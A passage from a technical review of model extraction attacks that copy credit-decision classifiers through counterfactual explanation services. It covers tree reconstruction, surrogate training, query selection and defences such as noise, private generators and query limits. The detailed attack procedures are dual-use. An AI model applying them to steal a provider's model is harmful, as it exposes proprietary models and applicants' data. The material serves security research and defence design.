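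The ratio becomes very large when there are many features. For 20 features with one split level each, it is about 51,000 or 100,000, depending on the denominator. Khouna and colleagues prove that no pure divide-and-conquer method, which cuts a box at the counterfactual and then treats the pieces as separate problems, can achieve a better ratio. Querying a corner or a random point instead of the centre doesn't help, because wherever the attacker queries, there is a tree whose least useful split lies just beyond that point.

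The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who uses what they learn in one box to choose boxes elsewhere. In the three-answer example, TRA finds the split at $x_2 = 0.7$ in the left half on its second query. The attacker could then guess that the split runs across the whole square and ask for a counterfactual anywhere above it. There is none, so one query closes the entire upper box, and two more close the boxes below. The total is five queries, as many as the attacker who knew where to start needed. Khouna and colleagues suggest that future work look for methods beyond divide and conquer.

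### Experiments on single trees

The experiments used five datasets with two classes each. After preprocessing, COMPAS had 5 features, Default Credit 14, German Credit 19, Adult Income 41 and Student Performance 43. The targets were decision trees with maximum depths from 4 to 10 or no depth limit, each trained with five random seeds.

PathFinding, the older attack in the comparison, also recovers trees exactly, or to any precision the attacker chooses. Tramèr and colleagues published it in 2016. It uses no counterfactuals but requires the service to return an identifier for the leaf each query reaches. The attacker varies one feature at a time until the identifier changes, which shows where the leaf ends, and then explores the neighbouring leaves in the same way. A forest has no single leaf for each input, so PathFinding doesn't work on forests.

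TRA usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding. Part of the reason must be that PathFinding locates each edge of a leaf by repeated halving, which takes about 17 queries at the $10^{-5}$ precision Khouna and colleagues used, while a counterfactual gives the value directly. The gap was smaller for large trees on Adult Income and Student Performance, which have the most features and so give TRA the most opportunity to make unnecessary cuts.

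Khouna and colleagues also compared TRA with ordinary training on counterfactuals and with DualCF, allowing each of these attacks 50 queries per node of the target tree. They measured fidelity every 20 queries on 3,000 uniformly drawn inputs. TRA's copy was the most faithful at any number of queries on all five datasets, so TRA is also the best choice for an attacker who has to stop early.

This comparison doesn't show how much of TRA's advantage comes from its better queries. TRA also got more informative answers, because it was the only attack that could specify the box in which the service searched for counterfactuals. A fairer test would give the surrogate-training attacks counterfactuals from the same boxes.

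Khouna and colleagues ran the surrogate-training attacks with both neural networks and trees as surrogates, and the neural networks always did worse. Knowing that the target is a tree therefore helps, but knowing its exact settings, such as its maximum depth, gave no advantage and sometimes slowed the attack.

The surrogates trained on DiCE's approximate counterfactuals were also usually more faithful than those trained on exact ones. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of DiCE's counterfactuals. In ordinary training, counterfactuals that overshoot the boundary may also reduce the boundary shift, because they move the surrogate's split further from the query.

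### Experiments on forests

The forests were all trained on COMPAS and had between 5 and 100 trees. An earlier version of the paper gives these averages for exact reconstruction:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | TRA queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

(The forests with 75 and 100 trees have fewer nodes than the one with 50, probably because the researchers pruned each forest by an amount that they tuned on validation data.)

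Across the individual forests, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power of 0.38, so ten times as many nodes required about 2.4 times as many queries. Khouna and colleagues attribute this slow growth to the large amount of redundancy in large forests. If each counterfactual changed one feature, 130 queries would produce a copy with about 65 leaves that makes exactly the same predictions as a forest with 6,855 nodes.

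COMPAS was a favourable dataset for this test because it had only five features, three of them binary. A binary feature can have only one split level however many trees use it, so most nodes in a large COMPAS forest must repeat splits that other nodes already make. On Adult Income, with 41 features, a forest could combine its splits in far more ways, and the COMPAS results don't show how the number of queries TRA needs would grow there.

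The surrogate-training attacks used 3,000 queries against each forest and reached a fidelity of 98 to 100 percent on test records. The researchers chose 3,000 to give these attacks time to converge, so dividing it by TRA's 130 doesn't measure how many queries TRA saves. The plots of fidelity against queries give a better comparison, and TRA again reached perfect fidelity much sooner. An attacker satisfied with 99 percent may still prefer to train a surrogate, because surrogate training works with ordinary counterfactuals.

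### Which services would give these answers

TRA needs the service to accept a search region, and an ordinary service might do this. For example, a tool that helps refused applicants might let them enter limits such as "I can't earn more than 40 or reduce my debt below 10", which define a box around the applicant's current position. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) designed OCEAN, the generator used in the TRA experiments, to handle many kinds of extra constraints. The defences that Khouna and colleagues suggest include refusing or limiting search regions.

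Without search regions, the attacker can still find split levels, but known boundaries keep it from finding unknown ones that are further from the query. The proof of completeness also fails, because an ordinary Euclidean counterfactual shows that the label is constant within a ball around the query, and a finite number of balls inside a box cannot fill its corners.

The service must also be right when it reports that no counterfactual exists. For a single tree, the provider can easily verify this by checking whether any leaf with a different label overlaps the box. Forests are harder to check because their predictions combine the votes of all the trees. OCEAN translates the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a solver can prove that such a problem has no solution. But Parmentier and Vidal note that most generators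 use heuristics whose results depend on where the search starts. If a heuristic search misses a small leaf, TRA closes the box with the wrong label in that part, and the attacker wrongly believes the copy is exact.

Restricting the search to plausible counterfactuals causes the same error. OCEAN can test for unusual inputs and search only among realistic ones. An answer of "none" then means only that no realistic input in the box has a different label. The copy might still be accurate for real applicants, but it would no longer be functionally equivalent to the original.

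TRA works with any locally optimal counterfactual, not just the closest one. A counterfactual is locally optimal if no small adjustment can bring it closer to the query while keeping the new label. In the two-split example, (0.5, 0.4) is the closest counterfactual of (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.1. A point just past (0.7, 0.5) is twice as far away but also locally optimal, because moving it slightly to the left changes its label back to refusal. Either counterfactual reveals a true split level and lets TRA continue, and the choice affects only the order of the cuts.

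Many heuristic generators wouldn't meet even this condition, because they stop as soon as the label changes. A provider could fix this by moving each changed feature back towards the query until the label is about to flip, which also gives applicants less demanding advice. If the provider doesn't, the attacker can do the same with about 17 label queries per feature for a precision of $10^{-5}$. Khouna and colleagues report in their slides that TRA also works with non-optimal counterfactuals. That makes the attack practical against more services, but refining the counterfactuals that a heuristic finds can't make up for the ones it misses.

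TRA also needs a service that explains both approvals and refusals. It queries the centre of each box whatever the centre's label, and a lender that explains only refusals would return nothing for an approved centre. The attacker couldn't tell whether the box was uniform or the lender had declined to explain. They could look for a refused input elsewhere in the box and query that instead, but a fully approved box has no such input, so the attacker could never close it.

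## Choosing the next query when the budget is small

An attacker with 100 calls can write down all the inputs beforehand and send them as a batch, or wait for each answer before choosing the next input. In sequential querying, the next input depends on everything the attacker has seen so far:

$$x_{t+1} = \pi(x_1, a_1, \dots, x_t, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the service's answer to $x_t$ and $\pi$ is the attacker's selection rule. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues explain that attackers reduce the number of queries this way, because earlier answers help them design more informative ones. Counterfactuals leave less to gain, since they already do some of the work that a selection rule does for an attacker who gets only labels.

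Suppose a lender looks at one feature between 0 and 1 and approves everyone above an unknown threshold. Labels for 100 random queries locate the threshold to within about 0.02 on average. An attacker who chooses each query to halve the remaining interval does slightly better with six labels. One exact counterfactual gives the threshold, wherever the query was, so choosing queries sequentially no longer has an advantage. Some of the advantage returns with more features, because the boundary is then a surface and a counterfactual gives only one point on it.

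### How many rounds the published attacks take

Many published attacks fall between a fixed batch and a fully sequential search. Counting rounds helps to compare them. A round is a set of queries that the attacker can send before seeing the answer to any of them.

| Attack | Rounds | What earlier answers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs with their counterfactuals | 1 | nothing |
| Counterfactual chain (DualCF) | 2 | the second round's inputs are the first round's counterfactuals |
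| Basis queries for a linear model | 2 | the first counterfactual gives the direction used to build the other queries |
| Region splitting for trees | one per level of cuts | where to cut each box |
| Halving with labels only | about 10 per search | which half of the segment to keep |

Otto and colleagues describe their basis method as a sequence of queries, but only the first answer affects the later queries (unless the first input lies on the boundary), so the attacker can send the rest together. Region splitting also needs fewer rounds than queries, because the attacker can search all the boxes at a given level together. The five-query example in the section on trees takes three rounds.

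Applicants who pool old letters from a bank have only one round of queries, and it is already over. An attacker with live access can run more rounds, but has to wait between them and, for some selection rules, retrain the surrogate each time.

### Selection rules from label-only attacks

Attackers who get only labels have borrowed three rules from active learning. Under the uncertainty rule, the attacker trains a provisional surrogate $s$ and queries the candidate input whose approval probability $s(x)$ is closest to 0.5. Under the disagreement rule, the attacker trains several surrogates on the same answers and queries the candidate on which their votes are most evenly split. The spread rule needs no surrogate. The attacker picks the candidate farthest from everything queried so far,

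$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x}\, \min_{i \le t} \lVert x - x_i \rVert.$$

CoreSet, which the *DualCF* researchers used for one of their label-only baselines, is a rule of this third kind.

*ALDEN* (2026), a paper about extracting private data from retrieval systems, summarises the early results on choosing queries. In 2020, Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave one of the first theoretical analyses, which showed that uncertainty sampling can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to learn linear classifiers and decision trees. In the same year, Pal and colleagues presented ActiveThief, which copies neural image and text classifiers using queries chosen from unlabelled public data. *ALDEN* reports that ActiveThief used only 10 to 30 percent of the query budget, but does not say which attack set the full budget.

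These rules judge a query by what its label might reveal, so they can choose badly when the service also returns a counterfactual. For example, suppose a linear model answers "yes" when $2x_1 - x_2 \ge 3$, and distance is the largest change to any one feature. The first query, (3, 0), returns the counterfactual (2, 1), which proves that (4, 0) is also a "yes". Every surrogate consistent with that answer agrees about (4, 0), so neither the uncertainty rule nor the disagreement rule would choose it. But querying (4, 0) would return the counterfactual (7/3, 5/3), a second point on the boundary, and two points determine the line.

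An attacker could adapt the disagreement rule by having each surrogate predict the counterfactual instead of the label. The attacker would then query the candidate whose predicted counterfactuals are farthest apart. This takes more computing, because the attacker has to search for a counterfactual in every surrogate for every candidate, but it uses no extra calls.

### Covering the boundary

Labels are most informative near the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees only labels tries to query points close to it. An exact counterfactual is already on the boundary, but the attacker still has to choose queries whose counterfactuals reach every part of it.

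The disc from the section on curved boundaries shows how much the spacing of the counterfactuals matters. The target approves inputs within 0.4 of the centre of a unit square, and the attacker encloses the approved region with the tangent lines at eight counterfactuals. The copy is wrong on 2.8 percent of the square if the counterfactuals are evenly spaced around the whole circle, and on 27 percent if they are evenly spaced along one quarter of it. All the counterfactuals lie exactly on the boundary in both cases, but the largest distance from a boundary point to its nearest counterfactual is 0.16 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. This distance is the $\delta$ in Dissanayake and Dutta's Lipschitz bound, which assumes that the counterfactuals are well spaced.

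Spreading out the queries doesn't necessarily spread out the counterfactuals. The inputs (0.95, 0.95) and (0.8, 0.8) are 0.21 apart, but they lie on the same diagonal from the centre of the disc and get the same counterfactual, (0.78, 0.78). The attacker therefore has to measure how spread out the counterfactuals are, and needs a surrogate to predict where a new one will fall.

Querying close to the boundary still helps the attacker choose which part of it to learn about. A distant query returns a counterfactual on whichever part of the boundary happens to be nearest, whereas a close query returns one near itself. Some places, such as the tip of a long, thin refused region, can only be reached with close queries. A query on the surrogate's boundary also tests the surrogate, because the distance to its closest counterfactual is the distance to the target's boundary. If that distance is large,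 the surrogate is wrong there, and the counterfactual helps to correct it.

This suggests querying points on the surrogate's boundary that are as far as possible from all the counterfactuals collected so far. On a one-sided service, the attacker should move each query slightly towards the refused side, because the service returns no counterfactual for an approval.

The possible gain from such a rule depends on how many flat pieces make up the boundary and how many inputs lead to each. Suppose there are 100 pieces and random queries are equally likely to lead to each of them. A batch of 100 random queries then misses about 37 pieces on average, while perfectly chosen queries would miss none. With only 20 equally likely pieces, the random batch has at most a 12 percent chance of missing any, so selection could hardly improve on it. The largest gain comes from pieces that few inputs lead to.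 If only one input in 1,000 leads to a particular piece, a random batch of 100 misses it about nine times out of ten.

Dissanayake and Dutta suggested combining active learning with counterfactuals as future work in 2024, but it seems no one has published a test of this on neural targets since. The *DualCF* experiments included both methods, but applied active learning (CoreSet) only to the attacker who saw no counterfactuals. DualCF's own training points end up near the decision boundary wherever the queries start, but they are not guaranteed to cover all of it.

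Some later studies come close to addressing this question. Khouna and colleagues suggest, again as future work, reordering the list of unexplored boxes during their attack on trees. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) focuses on small budgets and warns that clamping can overfit with few queries, but its remedy is a different surrogate. In *ACE* (2025), Guerrero and Rojas choose queries adaptively to approximate the decision boundary with fewer evaluations, but they do so to produce counterfactuals for a black-box model, not to copy it.

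A simple, direct test would compare random inputs with inputs chosen to spread out the counterfactuals, keeping the target, the training loss and the 100-call budget the same.

### Choosing queries from feature importance

The most detailed recent evidence on query selection comes from services that return a different kind of explanation. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), by the three researchers who later wrote the *SoK* review, presents an attack guided by the feature-importance explanations LIME and SHAP. The attacker

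1. starts with a few inputs from each class (one per class with LIME and five with SHAP in the later tests),
2. queries an input and picks the three features with the most influence on the decision,
3. makes new inputs that each change one of those features, and adds them to a queue,
4. takes the next input from the queue, and continues until the budget runs out.

With LIME, the attacker uses the edges of the feature's current bin to choose the new value. *AUTOLYCUS* reports that making a partial copy this way takes fewer queries than attacks that reconstruct the model exactly, with comparable accuracy and similarity to the target.

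In *CUTPURSE*, Magara and colleagues examined the parts of this attack separately on six tabular datasets, with logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests as targets. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for the smallest dataset. For the main comparisons, they retrained each target on ten splits of the data and gave the competing attacks the same starting inputs.

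On average, ranking features by importance was no better than choosing them at random (−0.2 points with SHAP and −0.6 with LIME), but some individual effects were large, in both directions. On the mushroom data, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression.

Bin edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average. On crop data, attackers needed only one example per class to calculate edges that were as useful as the service's for some targets. The service's edges had a clear advantage only when the attacker had examples from about a third of the classes, in which case they added 5.4 points on average.

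Because attackers can usually do without the service's edges, Magara and colleagues built CUTPURSE, an attack that never calls an explanation service. It has three phases:

1. **Spread.** The attacker combines or alters known inputs, discards results that are too far from the original examples, and repeatedly picks the one farthest from the inputs already in the pool.
2. **Boundary search.** The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, builds a new input between them, and halves the segment from there eight times. All eight midpoints go into the training set.
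3. **Local changes.** The attacker continues as in AUTOLYCUS, but with randomly chosen features and home-made bin edges.

The table gives the average fidelity over all 30 combinations of dataset and target.

| Attack | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Random features, fixed steps | 68.8% |
| Service's ranking, no bin edges | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS (service's ranking and bin edges) | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own bin edges | 76.8% |
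| CUTPURSE | 80.1% |

On the four datasets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.9 points. Some of this lead came from CUTPURSE adjusting its steps to the scale of each feature, while AUTOLYCUS used a fixed step. The lead was 5.5 points when both attacks used scaled steps and 4.0 when both used fixed steps. CUTPURSE did 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets with only categorical features, where there is no meaningful midpoint or bin edge between values such as two kinds of mushroom cap.

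Spread and boundary search contributed about equally, 1.8 and 1.6 points, in a separate test on five datasets. Naive Bayes gained almost entirely from spread, while random forests and logistic regression gained almost entirely from boundary search. (The figure for boundary search also includes some effect of the bin edges.)

CUTPURSE is less reliable with a small budget. With 100 queries, it can use 40 on boundary search and 15 on spread, leaving 45 for the last phase. At that budget it did worse than AUTOLYCUS on some targets, even when AUTOLYCUS had no bin edges, but it caught up by 250 queries. On the breast-cancer data, however, where the whole budget was 100 queries, CUTPURSE averaged 79 percent fidelity across the five targets and AUTOLYCUS averaged 73 percent. That test set had only 85 records, so a single disagreement changes fidelity by 1.2 points.

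The 40 queries for boundary search cover five pairs of inputs, so they locate about five points near the boundary. A service that returns a counterfactual with each label would supply 40 such points for the same number of queries. So an attacker with counterfactuals could probably skip the boundary search and just spread its queries across the input space. This is a guess, because the study didn't test a counterfactual service or neural targets. Copying was also easier in the study because attackers received class probabilities and used surrogates of the same type as the target.

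### What 100 calls can achieve

The table compares what an attacker can get with 100 calls if the service returns the label and any explanation together, so that each input takes one call. The neural-network results are measured on held-out records from the home-equity data.

| Strategy | Target | Service | Result with 100 calls | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Euclidean counterfactual | linear | one- or two-sided | exact copy from a single counterfactual | proof |
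| Basis queries | linear | one- or two-sided | exact copy with up to about 99 features | proof |
| Halving | linear | labels only | close copy with about eight features | proof |
| Counterfactual chain | linear | two-sided | exact copy after two calls, if both overshoots are equal | proof |
| Region splitting | tree or forest | two-sided, accepts search regions | exact copy if it needs no more than 50 boxes | proof |
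| CUTPURSE | logistic regression, tree, forest | labels and probabilities | 78%, 73% and 83% on breast-cancer data | experiment |
| Random batch, ordinary training | neural network | two-sided | 92–94% | experiment |
| Random batch, clamping | neural network | one-sided | 90–95% | experiment |
| Counterfactual chain (DualCFX) | neural network | two-sided | no exact figure published; 91–97% with 200 calls | experiment |
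| Active selection with counterfactuals | neural network | one- or two-sided | unknown | none |

The percentages can't be used to rank the strategies, because the experiments used different targets and reference sets. All the exact results require exact, unrestricted counterfactuals. Region splitting needs $2N-1$ queries for a copy with $N$ boxes, which gives the limit of 50 boxes. This limit assumes that each counterfactual changes one feature. A target with two features and six split levels on each has at most 49 boxes, so 97 queries are always enough. The five-tree COMPAS forests took 74 queries on average.

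The upper end of the range for clamping comes from an experiment in which the surrogate was smaller than the target. Dissanayake and Dutta measured 95 percent fidelity with clamping and 91 percent with ordinary training, using 100 queries and one-sided counterfactuals. They also tested clamping on linear and random-forest targets, though an attacker who knows the target is linear has no reason to train a surrogate.

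Otto and colleagues prove their result for basis queries on a two-sided service, but a one-sided service offers little extra protection. The attacker's only extra work is to find one refused input. After getting its counterfactual, the attacker can make all the remaining queries inside the ball of known refusals around that input, and the service will explain them all.

The best strategy depends on the type of target, which the attacker may not know. A few early queries can help identify it. Under Euclidean distance, the changes from queries to their counterfactuals are all parallel for a linear target, so two changes that clearly aren't parallel rule out a linear model. If counterfactuals for different queries keep changing a feature to the same value, such as an income of 35, the target is probably a tree or a forest. Otherwise, the attacker can treat the target as a neural network and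 train the copy on the answers already collected.

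## How the explanation service can leak less, and at what cost

A lender that has to explain its refusals can still choose which counterfactual to return, whom to give it to, and how many answers each person gets. It can also mark its counterfactuals so it can later recognise a model trained on them. Small inaccuracies in the answers can spoil attacks that solve exactly for a linear model or a tree. Attacks that train a surrogate tolerate much more error, so they are harder to stop.

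### Returning a different kind of counterfactual

Dissanayake and Dutta copied a home-equity model using six kinds of one-sided counterfactual. The target had hidden layers of 20, 30 and 10 neurons, and the surrogate had hidden layers of 10 and 20. Each cell gives fidelity in percent, first with ordinary training and then with clamping. Clamping uses the loss function that ignores counterfactuals already on the approved side of the surrogate's boundary.

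| Counterfactual returned | Held-out records, 100 queries | Held-out records, 200 queries | Uniform inputs, 100 queries | Uniform inputs, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest (Euclidean) | 91 / 95 | 93 / 96 | 91 / 93 | 93 / 95 |
| Sparse (smallest sum of changes) | 93 / 95 | 94 / 96 | 89 / 92 | 91 / 95 |
| Actionable (DiCE, four features frozen) | 93 / 94 | 95 / 95 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 94 |
| Nearest approved record | 93 / 95 | 94 / 96 | 93 / 93 | 94 / 95 |
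| Robust (ROAR) | 91 / 92 | 93 / 95 | 87 / 85 | 92 / 92 |
| Generated (C-CHVAE) | 77 / 80 | 78 / 82 | 90 / 89 | 85 / 78 |

ROAR searches for counterfactuals that stay valid if the model changes slightly. C-CHVAE uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses records into a few numbers and turns such numbers back into realistic records. C-CHVAE varies those numbers until the model's decision changes.

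Clamped surrogates reached 92 to 96 percent on held-out records with the first five kinds. With C-CHVAE, they reached only 80 percent after 100 queries and 82 percent after 200.

Distance from the boundary partly explains how much a counterfactual leaks. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.50 on a single feature, and the attacker has one refused query at 0.30. If the counterfactual is at 0.52, the attacker can infer that the boundary lies between 0.30 and 0.52, whereas a counterfactual at 0.80 only narrows it to between 0.30 and 0.80. Dissanayake and Dutta plotted the target model's scores for different kinds of counterfactuals and found that all but the closest kind often lay well inside the approved region.

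But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest approved records were also often far from the boundary and still gave 95 to 96 percent with clamping. Dissanayake and Dutta don't say why C-CHVAE did so much worse. Its counterfactuals may cover only a small part of the approved region, but that is a guess.

A distant counterfactual can also make clamping worse than ordinary training. In the one-feature example with the counterfactual at 0.80, ordinary training puts the surrogate's boundary halfway, at 0.55, while clamping lets it move as far as 0.80. In the experiment, clamping did worse only on uniform inputs, with ROAR at 100 queries and with C-CHVAE at both budgets.

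Doubling the number of C-CHVAE queries lowered the clamped surrogate's fidelity on uniform inputs from 89 to 78 percent, so the extra counterfactuals seem to have hurt its training. An attacker who noticed this could discard the counterfactuals and train on the labels alone. The comparison doesn't include a surrogate trained that way, so it doesn't show whether 82 percent is the best an attacker could do against this service.

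Dissanayake and Dutta didn't measure how much each kind of counterfactual requires users to change. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (Guo, Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for C-CHVAE. On credit-card data, the sum of absolute changes averaged 4.40 for C-CHVAE, 3.98 for DiCE and 5.18 for Growing Spheres, a random search. C-CHVAE therefore required about as much change as other practical generators, though all three must require at least as much as an exact search for the smallest total change.

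### Adding noise to each answer

The lender from the earlier sections approves applicants when 4 × income − 3 × debt is at least 130, in thousands of pounds. The closest counterfactual for an applicant at (40, 30) is (49.6, 22.8), and the direction of the change reveals the weights. If the lender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to both numbers, a single answer no longer gives the exact rule. But the attacker can send the same query 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.2. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who doesn't adapt in this way.

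The lender can prevent this averaging by always giving the same answer to the same query, either by storing its answers or by computing the noise from the query with a secret key. The attacker can then send 100 slightly different applicants. Their exact counterfactuals lie on one line if the boundary is straight, and fitting a line through the noisy ones averages out much of the noise. On a curved boundary this works only over short stretches, so the attacker needs more queries.

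Noise also makes some of the advice wrong. The score changes by five points for each unit moved at right angles to the boundary, so the noise gives the counterfactual's score a standard deviation of 10 points. If the lender adds this noise to a counterfactual exactly on the boundary, half of the applicants who follow the advice are refused again. To make about 98 percent of the answers valid, the lender must aim 20 points past the threshold, which lengthens the recommended change from 12 units to 16. Fresh noise on each answer also gives identical applicants different advice.

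Adding a small amount of noise to the explanations may barely affect the attacker's copy. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test on image classifiers that returned explanations from LIME or Grad-CAM, which highlights the influential parts of an image. Perturbing the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

### Differentially private counterfactuals

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on any one person's record. In Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism*, the output is a counterfactual $\xi(q, f, D)$ for a query $q$, which the generator computes from the model $f$ and the training data $D$. For any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers $O$, they require

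$$\Pr[\xi(q,f,D_1) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\xi(q,f,D_2) \in O].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or replacing one person can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5 percent. The full definition applies the same limit to the combined answers to any sequence of queries.

Their method adds the noise while training the generator:

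1. It trains an autoencoder on the data, with random noise in the coefficients of the training loss.
2. It encodes the records and averages the codes in each class, which gives a noisy prototype of an approved or refused applicant.
3. For each query, it uses the prototypes to search for a realistic counterfactual close to the query.

Any calculation that uses only a differentially private result keeps the privacy guarantee, so the search can answer any number of queries without adding more noise. An attacker therefore can't average the noise away by repeating a query.

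This guarantee protects the training records but doesn't limit what the answers reveal about the model, because the same $f$ appears on both sides of the inequality. A generator that ignored the training data and returned the exact closest counterfactual would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$, yet one of its answers would reveal an entire linear model. Yang and colleagues report that their method reduced extraction in experiments. The definition doesn't require this, so the reduction must come from the counterfactuals being less informative.

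Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how private training of the explanation generator affects copying. The generator is a neural network that learns to produce counterfactuals. During its training, they limited how much each example could change the weights and added noise to each weight update. The attacker knew nothing about the data and drew every feature at random between −3 and 3. The table shows fidelity with ordinary training as the query budget rose from 50 to 1,000.

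| Dataset | No counterfactuals | Private counterfactuals | Ordinary counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 57–76% | 60–81% | 80–85% |
| Credit-card fraud | 58–75% | 52–79% | 83–90% |
| California housing | 57–74% | 57–67% | about 10 points above no counterfactuals |

Private counterfactuals removed most of the attacker's advantage, even when the surrogate also learned to match the target's probabilities. On the credit data, this stronger attack reached 83 to 87 percent with 50 to 200 queries and ordinary counterfactuals, but only 60 to 75 percent with private ones.

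Ezzeddine and colleagues also measured the quality of the explanations. In the table, the gain is the increase in the model's probability for the desired class, and the total change is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. The last column shows how badly an autoencoder trained on real data reconstructs the counterfactual, so higher numbers mean less realistic counterfactuals. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary generator, then for the private one.

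| Dataset | Gain in probability | Total change | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.24 → 0.12 | 24.6 → 17.0 | 8.6 → 15.7 |
| Credit-card fraud | 0.70 → 0.45 | 35.3 → 10.5 | 3.1 → 4.7 |
| California housing | 0.63 → 0.68 | 3.9 → 1.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 |

An average gain of 0.12 suggests that many of the private "counterfactuals" for the credit data didn't change the decision. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't report the share that did. They interpret the smaller changes in the private answers as a loss of usefulness, although they define a smaller change as better. On the credit and housing data, the private answers were about as unrealistic as the random queries. Ezzeddine and colleagues consider this desirable, because a nonsense query then reveals nothing realistic, but they didn't test what a real applicant would receive.

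The paper gives the noise settings but no value for $\varepsilon$, so readers can't tell how strong the formal guarantee is. It also doesn't test an attacker who adapts to the noise. On the housing data, an attacker with the largest budget would have done better by discarding the private counterfactuals. An attacker with real records might do better on all three datasets. A later paper, *Explanations Leak* (2026), combines differential privacy with active learning, but it addresses membership inference, so its results don't show whether the combination prevents copying.

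### Returning real or anonymised records

The lender could return the most similar applicant it has approved instead of calculating a counterfactual. For the applicant at (40, 30), this might be someone at (52, 25), who is 13 units away instead of 12. The change, +12 in income and −5 in debt, would mislead an attacker who expected it to be perpendicular to the boundary.

In principle, such an answer reveals much less about the model. An exact counterfactual with 20 features can carry as much information as 200 labels, whereas the choice of one record from a list of 1,000 carries at most ten bits. Returning a record should therefore stop an attacker from copying a linear model with a single query. But it gave almost no protection against trained surrogates in Dissanayake and Dutta's comparison. Nearest records and closest counterfactuals both led to 95 percent fidelity at 100 queries and 96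 percent at 200 with clamping. Each answer still gave the attacker the record of a real approved applicant, which is useful training data for predicting decisions about other real people.

A real record helps applicants because it describes a combination of features that someone actually had. But it is less tailored to the person asking, and the answer can change when the lender adds or deletes records. The larger problem is privacy. Someone who knows a few facts about the person in the record might recognise the record and learn the rest, which researchers call an explanation linkage attack.

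The lender can reduce this risk by replacing exact values with ranges that several people share. The record at (52, 25) might become an income of 50 to 55 and a debt of 20 to 25. This makes the explanation less reliable. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25 fits both ranges, but the lender would refuse them because they score only 125.

Otto and colleagues mention earlier work that uses anonymisation to make counterfactuals more private, which lowers their quality. Guo and colleagues discuss a related method, which divides features into ranges to prevent linkage, and say that it doesn't generalise to other attacks such as model extraction. Neither paper reports how much anonymising the records reduces a copy's fidelity. The results for exact records suggest that the reduction would be small unless the ranges were wide.

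### Explaining only refusals

A provider that explains only refusals blocks DualCF and keeps the exact attack on trees from completing its search of regions where every input is approved. The table shows how much this restriction hindered trained surrogates in Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments, measured by fidelity on uniformly sampled inputs. All the surrogates used clamping.

| Dataset and surrogate architecture | One-sided, 100 starting inputs | One-sided, 200 starting inputs | Two-sided, 100 starting inputs |
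|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, same as target | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Credit default, different | 89% | 94% | 93% |
| Home equity, same as target | 84% | 89% | 98% |
| Home equity, different | 84% | 88% | 96% |

The two-sided attacker also collected the counterfactual of each counterfactual, so the last two columns represent the same number of calls if the target refuses half of the starting inputs. With the same number of calls, the attacker lost eight or nine points from one-sided answers on the home-equity data and little or nothing on credit default. On held-out records, the loss was one to six points.

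Refused applicants lose nothing under this policy, but approved borrowers can't find out how close they came to a refusal. Auditors also lose evidence about what the approvals depended on.

One-sided answers barely protect a linear model, and they don't stop refused applicants from pooling their explanations.

### Limiting calls and search regions

A limit on calls works only if it keeps attackers below the number they need. In the comparison of counterfactual types, halving the budget from 200 queries to 100 lowered clamped surrogates' scores on held-out records by at most three points, and usually by one. A limit of 100 per account would therefore leave most of these attacks nearly as successful as they were with 200 queries.

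A refused applicant might manage with a stricter limit of five calls, but someone comparing several loan amounts and repayment periods could run out. An attacker could still collect 100 answers through 20 accounts. Oksuz and colleagues point out that spreading queries over several identities weakens this defence, and that query limits protect less as each answer becomes more informative.

The lender could require proof of identity and answer only queries about the applicant's own verified data. That would make false accounts harder to create and prevent attackers from choosing arbitrary inputs. Applicants could still pool their explanations, however, and these could be very useful to an attacker, since Aïvodji and colleagues got their most faithful copies by querying real records.

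The service also needs to limit labels. An attacker without counterfactuals can find a boundary point with about ten labels, so withholding counterfactuals has less effect if labels remain free and unlimited. Magara and colleagues showed something similar for LIME. When the service withheld its bin edges, the CUTPURSE attack, which calculates its own, achieved 16.3 points more fidelity than the weakened AUTOLYCUS attack on targets with continuous features.

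The exact attack on trees also needs the service to accept search regions, which Magara and colleagues say deployed explanation services rarely do. Nobody seems to have measured how far fidelity would fall if a service refused search regions and the attacker adapted. Refusing them would disadvantage applicants with real constraints on what they can change.

Requiring the region to contain the applicant's current position wouldn't stop the attack, which already queries the centre of each box. The lender could let people fix features but not enter ranges, but this would only slow the attack, because an attacker could still fix every feature except one and search along that axis for a split.

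### Watching for suspicious queries

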